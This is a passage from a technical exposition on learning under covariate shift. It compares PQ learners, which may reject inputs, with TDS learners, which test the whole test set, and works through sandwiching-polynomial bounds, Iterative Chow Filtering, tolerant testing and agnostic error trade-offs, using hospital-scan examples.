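Comparing the bounds at a fixed gap makes the new ones look somewhat better than they are, because their degree grows faster as the gap shrinks. For intersections of ℓ halfspaces, using the new polynomials in Goel and colleagues' PQ learner changes the exponent from about ℓ⁶/(εη)² to about ℓ³/(εη)³. With ε = η = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new exponent is smaller only when ℓ ≥ 5. For arbitrary functions of many halfspaces, the improvement from exponential to polynomial in ℓ matters much more than the extra factor of 1/(εη).

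In March 2026, Klivans and colleagues noted that every analysis of PQ learning with sandwiching polynomials still needed L2 sandwiching, and they left open whether L1 was enough. Two months later, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* described a PQ learner that needs only L1 sandwiching.

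## Can rejecting points cost no more than ordinary learning?

For DNF formulas, the PQ learners of 2024 were far slower than ordinary learners. Suppose P is uniform over strings of d bits and the formula has s conjunctions, or *terms*. Without shift, Verbeurgt's 1990 algorithm learns the formula in time d^O(log(s/ε)), according to *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025). The bound of Goel and colleagues for PQ learning is about d^Õ(√s). If s = d², the exponent in this bound grows at least like d, compared with log d for Verbeurgt's algorithm, so the PQ learner is no faster than one that fills a table with the labels of all 2^d inputs.

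Constant-depth circuits had the same problem. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had shown in 1993 how to learn them without shift in *quasipolynomial* time, where the exponent of d grows only like a power of a logarithm. In May 2026, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues introduced a new filter in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* that closed most of the gap for both classes.

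### Why DNF formulas were expensive

Ordinary learners can ignore long terms. A term with 40 conditions holds for about one uniform input in a trillion, so leaving it out adds almost nothing to the error. Under covariate shift, however, every test point drawn from Q might satisfy that term, and a hypothesis without it could then be wrong on all of them.

Sandwiching polynomials have to bound the formula on those inputs too. The first, easy step is to bound the formula with two rules whose terms have at most 40 conditions each. Deleting every longer term gives a rule that is never above the formula, and cutting each longer term down to its first 40 conditions gives a rule that is never below it. If the formula has a million terms, the two rules differ on at most a 10⁶ · 2⁻⁴⁰ fraction of inputs drawn from P, or about one in a million.

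But these rules aren't low-degree polynomials yet. Each short term is a polynomial of degree at most 40, but their sum counts how many terms hold, which can be much larger than 1. (Decision trees avoid this because each input reaches only one leaf.) With the known ways of fixing the count, a degree of order log² s is enough for L1 sandwiching, where the average gap has to be small. The best known bound for L2 sandwiching, where the average squared gap has to be small, is much higher, at about √s.

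A sandwich can have a small average gap but a large average squared gap. For example, if the two polynomials differ by 1,000 on one input in a million and are equal everywhere else, the average gap is 0.001 but the average squared gap is 1.

Making the L1 gap extremely small may not be enough to prove an L2 sandwich for circuits. An L1 gap of β takes a degree of K · log₂(1/β), where K is a power of log s. The standard bound on the average square of a degree-k polynomial is at least 4ᵏ times the square of its average size. With this degree, 4ᵏ equals β^(−2K), so the bound on the average squared gap is no better than β^(2−2K), which grows as β shrinks when K is above 1.

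The L1 bounds come from research on pseudorandomness. A distribution over bit strings is *k-wise independent* if any k of its bits behave like independent fair coins. Every polynomial of degree k then has the same average as under uniform bits, so if a rule has an L1 sandwich of degree k, its average is within the gap of its uniform average. Conversely, linear programming duality shows that a sandwich of degree k exists if every k-wise independent distribution gives the rule nearly its uniform average. Braverman proved that constant-depth circuits meet this condition for large enough k, and *On Polynomial Approximations to AC^0* (Harsha and Srinivasan, 2016) improved the required k to (log s)^O(t) · log(1/β) for circuits of size s and depth t, where β is the error.

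### Chow parameters

In this section the labels are 0 and 1. Let h be the learned hypothesis. A *Chow parameter* of h is the average of h(x) times a product of coordinates of x, such as the average of h(x)·x₁x₃. When the product has no factors, the Chow parameter is the share of inputs that h labels 1. For example, if P is uniform on [−1, 1] and h labels x as 1 exactly when x ≥ 0, then the average of h(x) is 1/2 and the average of h(x)·x is 1/4.

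*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* already used these averages in 2024 to test whole sets. If the low-degree moments and the low-degree Chow parameters of h are about the same under P and Q, then L1 sandwiching is enough for h's accuracy on P to carry over to Q.

A selector can't generally make the Chow parameters match. For example, if P and h are the same as before and Q is uniform on [0, 1], every test point has predicted label 1, so the average of h is 1 under Q and 1/2 under P. If rejected points count as 0, the selector would have to reject half of [0, 1], which is a quarter of P, to lower the average under Q to 1/2. If it can reject at most 2% of P, it can reject at most 4% of [0, 1], so the average stays at 0.96 or above.

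As with moment matching, these rejections would be pointless, because Q has at most twice the density of P everywhere.

### Carrying the error over to Q

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues therefore replace matching with a one-sided condition. For some R > 1 and every polynomial p of degree at most k that is never negative, they want

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\,p(x)\,g(x)]\le R\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h(x)\,p(x)],$$

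$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[(1-h(x))\,p(x)\,g(x)]\le R\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[(1-h(x))\,p(x)],$$

up to small allowances. The first line concerns the inputs that h labels 1, and the second concerns those it labels 0. In the example on the line, both hold with R = 2 even if the selector accepts everything.

To see why this limits the errors, let f be the true rule, with p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up. A false positive has h = 1 and f = 0, so h(1 − f) is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Similarly, (1 − h)f picks out the false negatives. Since 1 − f is at most 1 − p_down and f is at most p_up,

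$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x),\,g(x)=1]\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[h\,(1-p_{\text{down}})\,g]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[(1-h)\,p_{\text{up}}\,g].$$

Neither 1 − p_down nor p_up is ever negative, so the one-sided condition applies to both. The right side is therefore at most

$$R\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h\,(1-p_{\text{down}})]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[(1-h)\,p_{\text{up}}]\right).$$

Under P, we can put f back in place of the polynomials. On each input only one of the two terms counts, and the replacement changes it by at most p_up − p_down. If β is the average of this gap under P, then

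$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x),\,g(x)=1]\le R\left(\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\beta\right).$$

A rejection rate of η requires R = 1/η. If errors and rejections are each limited to 2%, R is 50, so the training error of h and the gap β can add up to at most 0.04%. The full theorem also accounts for sampling error and requires β = εη/8, which is 0.005% here.

### Why predicted labels help

The proof for spectral outlier removal used differences between polynomials, such as p_down − p̂. These differences can be positive or negative, so the proof squared them to bound their size, and therefore needed the average *squared* gap to be small.

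In the new proof, h is a weight of 0 or 1 that selects one kind of error. It multiplies a sandwiching polynomial that already has the sign the proof needs, so nothing has to be squared. The proof uses only h's predictions, so h doesn't have to come from a polynomial. A hospital could run the filter with an existing neural network as h, provided the network has low error under P and the true rule has a low-degree L1 sandwich.

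Predicted labels can also reveal a shift directly. Suppose h labels 0.1% of P as 1, but 30% of the test points. With R = 50, the constant polynomial p = 1 violates the first inequality, since 30% is more than 50 × 0.1% = 5%. The filter can then reject every input that h labels 1, which removes only 0.1% of P. A constant has the same average under any distribution, so a filter that uses only inputs would need a more complicated polynomial to detect this change.

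The caution is justified if h has a training error of 0.04%, all of it false positives. h is then wrong on two fifths of the inputs it labels 1 under P, and the 30% of test points could all be false positives too. But the test data might instead come from a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease. The filter could then reject all the positive cases even if h labels them all correctly.

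### The filter

The PQ learner first fits a degree-k polynomial to the training labels by minimising the average absolute error, and chooses a cut-off to turn it into h. It then runs Iterative Chow Filtering on h and fresh unlabelled samples from P and Q.

For each predicted label, the filter considers polynomials whose average absolute value under P is at most about ε/R, counting inputs with the other predicted label as 0. Call these *small* for that label. Any polynomial with a larger average becomes small after scaling, so a test of the small ones covers the others too. (Their average square under P must also stay below a fixed limit.) Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, the filter works as follows:

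1. Reject every input where some polynomial that is small for its predicted label has an absolute value above a large cap B.
2. Find the predicted label and the small polynomial p for which the average of p over the test set is largest, counting rejected points and points with the other predicted label as 0.
3. If this average is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, consider the accepted test points that have this predicted label and |p(x)| > τ. Find the lowest τ for which their share of the test set is at least R times the probability of the same event under P.
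5. Reject every input with this predicted label and |p(x)| > τ, and return to step 2.

Suppose h misses a 40-condition term of the true formula, and 5% of the test points satisfy that term. The product of the term's first 12 conditions, each written as 0 or 1, is a nonnegative polynomial of degree 12. Its average under P is 1/4,096, and 50 times that is about 1.2%, but its average over the test points that h labels 0 is at least 5%. If the degree k is at least 12, the filter can't stop until it has rejected most of the points that satisfy the term.

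Step 2 searches over all small polynomials, including those that are sometimes negative. Restricting the search to nonnegative polynomials would be harder, because even checking whether a degree-4 polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is NP-hard. The limits on average absolute value and average square make the search a convex program, solvable in time polynomial in d^k and the sample sizes.

As in spectral outlier removal, the rejection limit holds because each cut removes a much larger fraction of the test set than of P. Here the fraction is at least R times larger, so the cuts together remove at most 1/R of P. The cap and sampling error raise this limit to (1 + ε)/R.

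A suitable τ always exists, by the same area argument as before. The full algorithm also requires each cut to remove a small fixed share of the test set, which limits the number of rounds regardless of sample size.

The guarantee holds with high probability for any fixed pair of polynomials, rather than for all polynomials at once. This is enough because P and f fix the sandwiching polynomials before the learner draws its samples, even though the learner never has access to them.

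### The new running times

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues compare the following running times when the limits on errors and rejections are constant. A *polynomial threshold function* labels an input by the sign of a polynomial, so a halfspace is the degree-1 case.

| Class | P | PQ learning with L1 sandwiching | Earlier PQ learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | uniform bits | polynomial in d | 2^O(d) |
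| Polynomial threshold functions of constant degree | Gaussian | polynomial in d | 2^poly(d) |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | log-concave | polynomial in d | none |
| DNF formulas of size s | uniform bits | d^O(log² s) | d^Õ(√s) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | uniform bits | d^((log s)^O(t)) | d^(√s · (log s)^O(t)), formulas only |

The third row had no earlier entry because Goel and colleagues' theorem also requires a bound on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials, and nobody has proved one for the known polynomials in this case. The new theorem doesn't require such a bound.

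For a DNF formula with a million terms, log₂ s is about 20, so with all constants set to 1, the new exponent is about 400 and the older one is √s = 1,000. Neither algorithm could run in practice, and even d^400 steps would take longer than building a table of all 2^d labels unless d is above about 4,900. The new algorithm's advantage grows with the number of terms. Squaring that number to 10¹² raises the new exponent to about 1,600 and the older one to a million.

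The figure of 1,000 also leaves out logarithmic factors. Goel and colleagues' bound for formulas multiplies √s by (log(s/ε))^(5t/2). This logarithmic factor is at least three million here if we treat the DNF formula as having depth 2. The new bound for circuits has similar factors. *On the Probabilistic Degree of OR over the Reals* (2018) gives the exponent of log s as 2.5t + O(1), so the main improvement for formulas is the removal of √s.

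Bounds that are "polynomial in d" can involve even larger numbers. For threshold functions of degree 2 on uniform bits, the exponent is about 1/(εη)⁹, which is 10¹⁸ when both limits are 10%. For functions of several halfspaces, the exponent is itself exponential in 1/(εη)⁴. The exponents for DNF formulas and circuits grow much more slowly, only with log(1/(εη)).

Some classes, such as halfspaces and their intersections, gain little. Their exponents are about the same as with spectral outlier removal because the L1 and L2 bounds behind these results are the same. Even for halfspaces, though, the error guarantee improves when no rule fits both sets of labels. L1 sandwiching is also enough for tolerant whole-set tests.

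### What P has to satisfy

The theorem requires P to be *hypercontractive*, which means that a low-degree polynomial can't owe most of its average size to extremely rare, enormous values. Formally, for some constant A, every polynomial p and every power t ≥ 2,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[|p(x)|^t\right]\le(At)^{t\cdot\deg(p)}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[|p(x)|]\right)^t.$$

Gaussians, all log-concave distributions and all distributions over independent bits satisfy this condition. Step 1 of the filter requires P to satisfy it, because otherwise the cap could reject too much of P. Q does not have to satisfy it.

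Even when P is hypercontractive, the class must also have a low-degree L1 sandwich under P. The bounds in the table cover only the distributions it lists, so the result for DNF formulas doesn't conflict with the barrier for learners that must handle every P.

### The gap that remains

For DNF formulas under uniform bits, PQ learning now takes quasipolynomial time, as ordinary learning does, but its exponent contains log² s rather than log s, where s is the number of terms. For a million terms, that is about 400 rather than 20. *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (2012) describes the ordinary running time as the fastest known from random examples. With membership queries, Jackson's Harmonic Sieve takes only polynomial time, but Alman and colleagues note that such methods depend on the bits being independent, and under Q they need not be.

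The result also shows that constant-depth circuits cannot separate PQ learning from TDS learning when P is fixed, at least if quasipolynomial time counts as efficient. Other classes might still separate the two, because some special classes have fast TDS learners but no comparably fast PQ learner is known for them.

For monotone functions, learning with rejection provably takes more samples than ordinary learning, because of the earlier lower bound of about 2^(0.04d) samples. An L1 sandwich of degree k would give a PQ learner that uses about d^O(k) samples, so any L1 sandwich for monotone functions must have degree at least order d/log d. It is an open question whether every class with an efficient PQ learner has a low-degree L1 sandwich.

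## How much shift can a whole-set test accept?

Moment matching can reject a test set because 0.1% of its points have moved. A tolerant TDS learner must instead accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most θ. In return, its error limit may grow with θ. Estimating the distance between P and Q first, the obvious way to build such a learner, takes far too much data.

### Why the learner can't just measure the distance

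Suppose P is uniform over d-bit strings. Bun and colleagues note that even deciding whether Q equals P or is far from P takes on the order of 2^(d/2) samples. When the inputs are continuous, no finite number of samples is enough.

One can test for equality by looking for repeated strings, which are twice as common if Q is uniform over a random half of the strings.

Tolerance makes the problem harder because repeats no longer show that Q is far from P. Suppose Q puts 1% of its probability on one string and spreads the rest evenly. Q is only 0.01 away from P, yet 1,000 draws contain about ten copies of that string. A tolerant test with θ = 0.02 has to accept this Q and reject the uniform distribution over half the strings, even though 1,000 draws from the latter will almost certainly contain no repeats.

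Goel and colleagues report that every existing tolerant test for real-valued inputs takes time and samples exponential in d, though this doesn't prove that no better test exists. For bit strings, a tolerant test provably needs at least the 2^(d/2) samples above, because it can also be used to test equality.

### What the learner has to check instead

A tolerant TDS learner has an easier task, because it doesn't have to reject every distant Q. Suppose P is Gaussian and Q is uniform over a fixed set of a million points drawn from P. The distance between P and Q is 1, but a hypothesis with low error under P almost certainly has low error on those points, so the learner may accept.

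Bun and colleagues study tests that ignore differences of this kind. They choose a family of events and define the *fooling distance* as the largest difference between an event's probabilities under P and Q, over all events in the family. The family might consist of every group of patients that a small decision tree can describe. The fooling distance equals the total variation distance if the family contains all events, and the discrepancy distance if it consists of the regions where two rules in C disagree.

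For a family of VC dimension v, a sample of order v/ε² is enough to estimate all the probabilities to within ε. For halfspaces in 100 coordinates and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 points.

The definition Bun and colleagues use requires acceptance only when Q = P, but a test that estimates the fooling distance can easily be made to tolerate some shift. If P and Q are within total variation distance θ, the probability of any event differs by at most θ between them, so the learner can accept whenever the estimated discrepancy is at most θ plus a small allowance. In the realizable setting, this discrepancy bound limits an accepted hypothesis's error to about θ + ε.

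Computing the discrepancy is still too slow, even for halfspaces. Bun and colleagues have fast tests for some families, but their general bound covers only the number of samples needed, not the running time.

### Filter, count, then answer everywhere

Goel and colleagues use spectral outlier removal, the filter from their PQ learner. For a chosen tolerance θ, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the filter with α = 1 on samples from P and Q to get a selector g.
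2. Estimate the share of Q that g rejects.
3. If the estimate exceeds 2θ plus a small allowance for sampling error, reject the whole test set.
4. Otherwise, fit a polynomial to the training labels by least squares and use its sign as h. Answer on every input, including those that g rejects.

In the realizable setting, the error after acceptance is at most 2θ + ε:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\;\le\;\underbrace{\Pr_{x\sim Q}[g(x)=0]}_{\le\,2\theta+\varepsilon/2}+\underbrace{\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x),\,g(x)=1]}_{\le\,\varepsilon/2}.$$

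The 2θ comes from the threshold in step 3, which must be high enough to accept every Q within distance θ of P. For such a Q, the filter's guarantee allows it to reject up to θ of P while removing outliers. Q can put up to θ more probability than P on the rejected region, so the filter may reject up to 2θ of Q. If the test set passes, h may be wrong on every point that g rejected.

In the earlier example with ten coordinates, 95% of Q is the same Gaussian as P and the other 5% lies at 300 and −300 on the first axis. With α = 1 and k = 1, the filter removes about 5.5% of the test set. The learner accepts the test set if θ = 0.05, because the threshold is then slightly above 10%, but rejects it if θ = 0.02, which puts the threshold slightly above 4%.

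The 2θ threshold is higher than necessary. Apart from the cap and sampling error, the filter's cuts remove at most about αθ/9 of P, as shown earlier. With α = 1, the filter therefore rejects at most 10θ/9 of Q, so a threshold slightly above 1.1θ would be enough.

The proof still uses L2 sandwiching for the points that g accepts. Keeping their contribution to the error below 1% requires an average squared gap of about five in a million. A PQ learner with both limits at 1% needs this gap to be 200 times smaller, because it sets α to 0.005 instead of 1.

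### Larger shifts that still pass

A test set can be much further than θ from P and still be harmless, for example if it contains familiar inputs in new proportions. Goel and colleagues prove that their learner also accepts some shifts of this kind. The condition is that, for some M < 2,

$$Q(T)\le M\cdot P(T)\quad\text{for every event }T.$$

The filter then rejects almost nothing from P, and therefore almost nothing from Q. (The theorem itself says that Q must be "1/2-smooth". Under the paper's definition, this would require every event to be at most half as likely under Q as under P, which is impossible for the event that contains all inputs. It presumably means M = 2, which is just outside the condition in the remark that the proof relies on.)

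Suppose a broken rib shows in 40% of the X-rays at the training hospital and 76% of those at a clinic, and the X-rays are otherwise alike. The total variation distance is 0.36, but no event is more than 1.9 times as likely at the clinic as at the hospital. The learner must therefore accept the clinic's X-rays with high probability, even if θ is only 0.01.

The guarantee also holds when Q is within distance θ′ of a distribution that satisfies the condition. The filter then rejects at most about 5θ′ of Q. The learner accepts if θ′ is at most 0.4θ, so the clinic's data can also contain a few outliers.

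The condition M < 2 appears stricter than necessary, given the filter's stopping rule. If Q(T) is at most M · P(T) for every T, the average of any squared normalised polynomial is at most M under Q. With α = 1, the filter cuts only when some such average exceeds 50, so, ignoring sampling error, it makes no cuts for any M up to 50. This covers the earlier trauma clinic, where broken ribs were five times as common as in the training data.

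A whole-set test can accept a shift even when the density ratio is very large. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian with ten coordinates and Q is the same distribution with every coordinate halved. At the origin, the density of Q is 1,024 times that of P, and the total variation distance is about 0.87. But the average square of a normalised polynomial of degree 2 is at most about 3.9 under Q, so the filter with k = 2 makes no cuts. Moment matching, however, rejects this change of scale.

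### Why the error has to grow with θ

A tolerant learner sometimes has to label inputs when its training data give no information about the correct labels. In the hospital example with a new cluster of scans, two rules in C agreed on every input that P can produce but disagreed throughout the cluster. If the cluster has probability θ under Q, any hypothesis's error rates under the two rules sum to at least θ.

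An ordinary TDS learner can reject such a test set, but a learner with tolerance θ must accept it with probability at least 1 − δ. For at least one rule, the tolerant learner therefore accepts with an error of at least θ/2 with probability at least (1 − δ)/2. This probability exceeds δ when δ < 1/3, so no tolerant learner can then guarantee an error below θ/2.

The bound rises to θ if all the shifted mass is at a single point. A hypothesis gives that point one label, so it mislabels all of the mass under one of the two rules. The slow discrepancy test achieves about θ + ε, so θ is the best possible error limit, up to ε, for classes with such a pair of rules.

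Halfspaces have nearly the same problem under a Gaussian P, even though P covers the whole space. Suppose one halfspace labels x as +1 when its first coordinate is at least 10, and another only when it is at least 30. They disagree with probability less than 10⁻²³ under P, so the training labels will almost certainly all be −1 under both. If Q moves 5% of the probability to a point whose first coordinate is 20, the learner has to accept the test set and guess that point's label.

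A PQ learner can refuse to answer on unfamiliar inputs, so its limit on selective error doesn't have to grow with the shift. This matters most if those inputs all come from one group of patients, because a tolerant TDS learner can meet its guarantee while misdiagnosing every member of that group.

Goel and colleagues' whole-set learner also computes a selector, but doesn't use it in step 4, only because TDS learning requires an answer on every input. A hospital that doesn't need an answer on every scan could keep the selector. In the realizable setting, wrong answers on the scans the selector accepts would then make up at most ε/2 of all scans.

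### From 2θ towards θ

The 2024 whole-set test based on Chow parameters needs only L1 sandwiching, but it doesn't extend to tolerant learning. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a tolerant version. The learner first fits a hypothesis h, uses h to run the Chow filter, and then accepts or rejects the test set based on how much the filter removed.

Each cut of this filter removes at least R times as large a share of the test set as of P, where the user chooses R > 1. If the filter rejects a share r of Q, it rejects at most r/R of P. When P and Q are within distance θ, and ignoring sampling error, this gives

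$$r\le\frac{r}{R}+\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\le\frac{R}{R-1}\,\theta .$$

The learner rejects the test set if the measured share is more than ε/4 above this bound. In the realizable setting, an accepted h has an error of at most Rθ/(R − 1) + ε. With R = 2, this is 2θ + ε, as before. A larger R brings this error bound closer to θ + ε but requires a tighter sandwich, with an average gap of at most ε/(16R). For θ = 5% and ε = 1%, the numbers are as follows.

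| R | Limit on error after acceptance | Largest average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.031% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 0.0063% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 0.00063% |

How much a larger R raises the degree bound depends on the class. For constant-depth circuits, the degree grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, so going from R = 2 to R = 10 raises the bound by about a fifth. For degree-2 polynomial threshold functions on uniform bits, the known bound grows like the ninth power of 1/gap, so the same change multiplies it by about two million.

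Counting the points that a PQ learner rejects also brings the error close to θ, but it requires a larger R. With this method, the rejection limit η adds directly to the error, so keeping the extra error to half a percentage point requires η = 0.5%, which corresponds to R = 200. In the direct analysis, the extra error is θ/(R − 1), so R = 11 is enough when θ = 5%.

If no rule fits both sets of labels, the full bound is

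$$\lambda_{\text{test}}+R\,(\lambda_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{opt}_{\text{train}})+\frac{R}{R-1}\,\theta+\varepsilon .$$

Here λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the rule that attains λ, and opt_train is the lowest training error in C. A large R now multiplies the training errors. Choosing R close to 1 gives a limit of λ + opt_train + 4√θ + ε, but this helps only for very small shifts, because the term 4√θ rises from 4% at θ = 0.01% to 89% at θ = 5%.

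### Tolerance without a shift between training and testing

Testable agnostic learning assumes no shift between training and test data, but it has the same weakness as the first TDS learners. Klivans and colleagues point out that the learner may reject when the inputs differ only slightly from the assumed distribution, such as a Gaussian. Goel and colleagues remove this weakness with the same filter. Their learner accepts whenever the input distribution is within distance θ of the assumed one, and its error is at most 2θ + ε above that of the best rule in C. The method also handles *nasty noise*, where an adversary looks at a clean training sample and replaces a fraction ν of the examples, both inputs and labels. The learner filters the sample and fits a polynomial to what remains. It needs no test because the model already limits the noise. Its error is at most 4ν + ε, while the best possible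 is 2ν. Of the 4ν, up to 2ν comes from examples the filter discards, ν from corrupted examples that survive it, and ν from the difference between the corrupted and clean samples. With 1% noise, the limit is 4% plus ε. For intersections of halfspaces, earlier algorithms whose running time was polynomial in d for a fixed error had errors of at least order √ν, or about 10% at this noise level, ignoring constants.

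## What does each model pay when no rule fits both sets of labels?

Real labels contain mistakes, so usually no rule in C is right on all the training and test data, and the joint error λ is above zero. A PQ learner then can't keep both its selective error and its rejection rate below order √λ, whereas a TDS learner that accepts can have an error of order λ. If λ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, at least one of the PQ learner's two rates is 10% or more, while the TDS learner's error can be 1%.

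### Why the error has to depend on λ

Suppose P = Q and the training labels follow a rule f₁ exactly. Another rule f₂ in C differs from f₁ on 1% of inputs, and the test labels might follow either one. If they follow f₁, then λ = 0. If they follow f₂, then λ = 0.01, because f₂ has 1% training error and no test error.

The learner never sees a test label, so it gets the same data in both cases. Its error must be near zero when λ = 0, so it must output a rule very close to f₁, which is wrong on about 1% of Q if the labels follow f₂. A TDS learner can't avoid this error by rejecting the test set, since P = Q. A PQ learner could reject the 1% where f₁ and f₂ differ, but C may contain many other rules that each differ from f₁ in a different place, and it can't reject all of those places. Klivans and colleagues prove that no TDS learner can avoid an error of order λ.

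### Ten rare findings

PQ learning does worse. Suppose 90% of a hospital's training scans are normal and look alike. The other 10% show ten rare findings, each with probability 1% under P. One of the findings is dangerous, but the hospital always missed it, so every training label is 0. A clinic sees only the ten findings, all equally often, and its labels are correct. Each rule in C labels exactly one kind of scan 1 and everything else 0, and C includes rules for kinds that neither the hospital nor the clinic ever sees. The rule for the dangerous finding has a training error of 1% and no test errors, so λ = 0.01.

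The learner cannot tell from the data which finding is dangerous. If it rejects j of the ten and answers 0 on the others, its rejection rate is j%. The dangerous finding is among the accepted ones with probability (10 − j)/10, in which case the selective error is 10%, so the expected selective error is (10 − j)%. The rejection rate and the expected error add up to 10%, or √λ, whatever j is. Answering 1 on a finding is worse than answering 0, because 1 is wrong nine times out of ten.

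This example is adapted from the one Goldwasser and colleagues use to prove their lower bound, with scans instead of whole numbers and slightly different probabilities. They prove that for any λ up to 1/2, the expected sum of selective error and rejection rate can be forced to be at least √(λ/8). The class has VC dimension 1. Unlike the earlier lower bound of order √(v/n), this one doesn't shrink as n grows, because the training labels are the same whichever finding is dangerous.

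Changing the number of findings shows how much error a strict rejection limit causes. With η = 2% and four findings of 1% each, the learner can reject only two. Half the time, the dangerous finding is one of the two it doesn't reject. That finding makes up a quarter of Q, so the expected error is 12.5%. In general, with 2η/λ findings, the expected error is at least λ/(4η).

### Reaching λ/η

Rejectron can match this trade-off after one change. The heavy weight it normally gives each training point would now exclude the rule f\* that attains λ, because f\* and h may disagree on some training points. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore lower the weight to some number w. In each round, the algorithm looks for the rule c with the largest value of

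$$D_{\text{test}}(c)-w\,D_{\text{train}}(c),$$

where, as before, the two terms count the accepted test points and the training points on which c and h differ. It stops when no rule scores above εn.

Every round that rejects points has a positive score, so it rejects more than w times as many test points as training points. There are only n test points to reject, so the algorithm rejects at most n/w training points over all rounds. Setting w = 1/η keeps the rejection rate on the training set at or below η.

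For the errors, let λ_train and λ_test again be the training and test errors of f\*. ERM gives h no more training errors than f\*, so the two disagree on at most a 2λ_train fraction of the training points. When the algorithm stops, f\* scores at most εn, so h and f\* disagree on at most a 2wλ_train + ε fraction of the test set among accepted points. Adding the test errors of f\* itself, and ignoring sampling error, gives

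$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[h(x)\neq y,\;g(x)=1]\;\le\;\lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac{2\lambda_{\text{train}}}{\eta}+\varepsilon .$$

Here Q also generates the test labels y. The error is of order λ/η, and choosing η = √λ makes both errors and rejections of order √λ.

In the example with ten findings, h labels every scan 0. A rule that picks out one finding disagrees with h on 10% of the test points and 1% of the training points. With w = 5, its score is 0.10n − 5(0.01n) = 0.05n, so the algorithm rejects that finding, and then the other nine in the same way. It rejects 10% of P and makes no errors. With w = 20, the score is −0.10n, so the algorithm accepts everything and is wrong on 10% of Q.

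The proven bounds are much weaker once their constants are included. If f\* has a training error of 1% and no test errors, the theorem for future inputs allows about 28% errors and 57% rejections, even with unlimited data. The learner also needs to know a bound on λ_train to choose the balanced w. It can't get this bound from the training labels alone, because λ_train is the training error of a rule that must also fit the test labels. A user can fix η instead, but then doesn't know how large the error may be.

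### Why rejecting the whole set is cheaper

The missed diagnosis adds so much error because each finding is ten times as common at the clinic as at the hospital. If Q equaled P, the dangerous finding would make up 1% of the test set, and answering 0 everywhere would give an error of 1%, which is λ.

A TDS learner only has to accept when Q = P, so it can reject the clinic's whole test set. A PQ learner must stay within its limit on rejections under P whatever Q is, so it can't reject all the rare findings just because they have become common.

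If running time doesn't matter, a TDS learner can use the discrepancy test. When the test accepts, the classical bound limits the test error to the training error of h plus λ + ε. That training error is at most about λ, so the test error is at most about 2λ + ε, or 2% plus ε in this example. Klivans and colleagues achieve test error of order λ in polynomial time for homogeneous halfspaces when P is log-concave with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. Their learner finds a halfspace with training error of order λ + ε, which must lie at a small angle to the best joint halfspace. It then checks that all halfspaces within that angle label the test set nearly the same way.

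The 10% and 1% figures aren't directly comparable, because the PQ limit applies to every Q, while the TDS limit applies only to test sets that the learner accepts. But the gap does mean that no algorithm, even with unlimited computation, can convert a TDS learner with error of order λ into a PQ learner that keeps both errors and rejections to that order.

### Errors in training cost more than errors in testing

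Goel and colleagues' efficient PQ learners have an error limit of order λ/η, which multiplies the whole of λ by 1/η. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* improves this to

$$\lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\lambda_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{opt}_{\text{train}}\right)+\varepsilon,$$

where opt_train is again the lowest training error in C. (If several rules attain λ, the definition uses the one with the smallest training error.) Rejectron's slower analysis from 2020 already treated the two parts differently, as the derivation above shows. The newer result obtains the split without Rejectron's slow ERM calls.

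Only the training error needs multiplying, because only training errors can become more common under Q. A region with 1% of P can have 10% of Q, and the penalty for rejecting it can still be too high. Test errors are already measured under Q, and they can't be avoided in general. If P and Q both put all their probability on a single point where 1% of the test labels are 1 and the rest are 0, any learner that predicts a label there is wrong at least 1% of the time.

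With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the limit is 1% + ε if f\* makes all its errors on test data and no other rule is needed to fit the training data. If f\* makes all its errors on training data, the limit is between 10% and 20%, depending on opt_train. When the errors come from bad labelling, a budget for checking labels can therefore be better spent on the training set. The √λ lower bound is also a bound of order √λ_train, because the rule for the dangerous finding makes no test errors.

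### Random mistakes are less harmful

The hospital in the example missed the dangerous finding every time, whereas *Massart noise* describes more random mistakes. A true rule f in C determines the correct labels, and each training label is flipped with a probability that may depend on the input but never exceeds some b < 1/2. Under this noise, the hospital would label the dangerous finding correctly more often than not, so enough examples would reveal the correct label.

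Goldwasser and colleagues show that PQ learning then needs no √λ term if errors are counted against the correct labels. If a rule differs from f on a fraction e of P, its noisy error exceeds that of f by at least (1 − 2b)e, so ERM on a large sample finds a rule very close to f. The learner uses this rule to relabel n fresh training inputs, then runs the ordinary Rejectron on them. With high probability all n new labels are correct, so the guarantee is almost the same as in the realizable setting.

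The relabelling requires on the order of vn²/(δ²(1 − 2b)²) extra examples. For v = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and b = 0.1, that is about 60 trillion, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### A benchmark without test labels

The usual agnostic guarantee for TDS learning is λ + opt_train + ε. If the training and test data come from the same labelled distribution, λ is twice the lowest error of any classifier in C. Ignoring ε, the guarantee is then three times the error that ordinary agnostic learning achieves. The TDS definition therefore didn't clearly include agnostic learning as a special case, and hardness results for agnostic learning didn't carry over to TDS learning.

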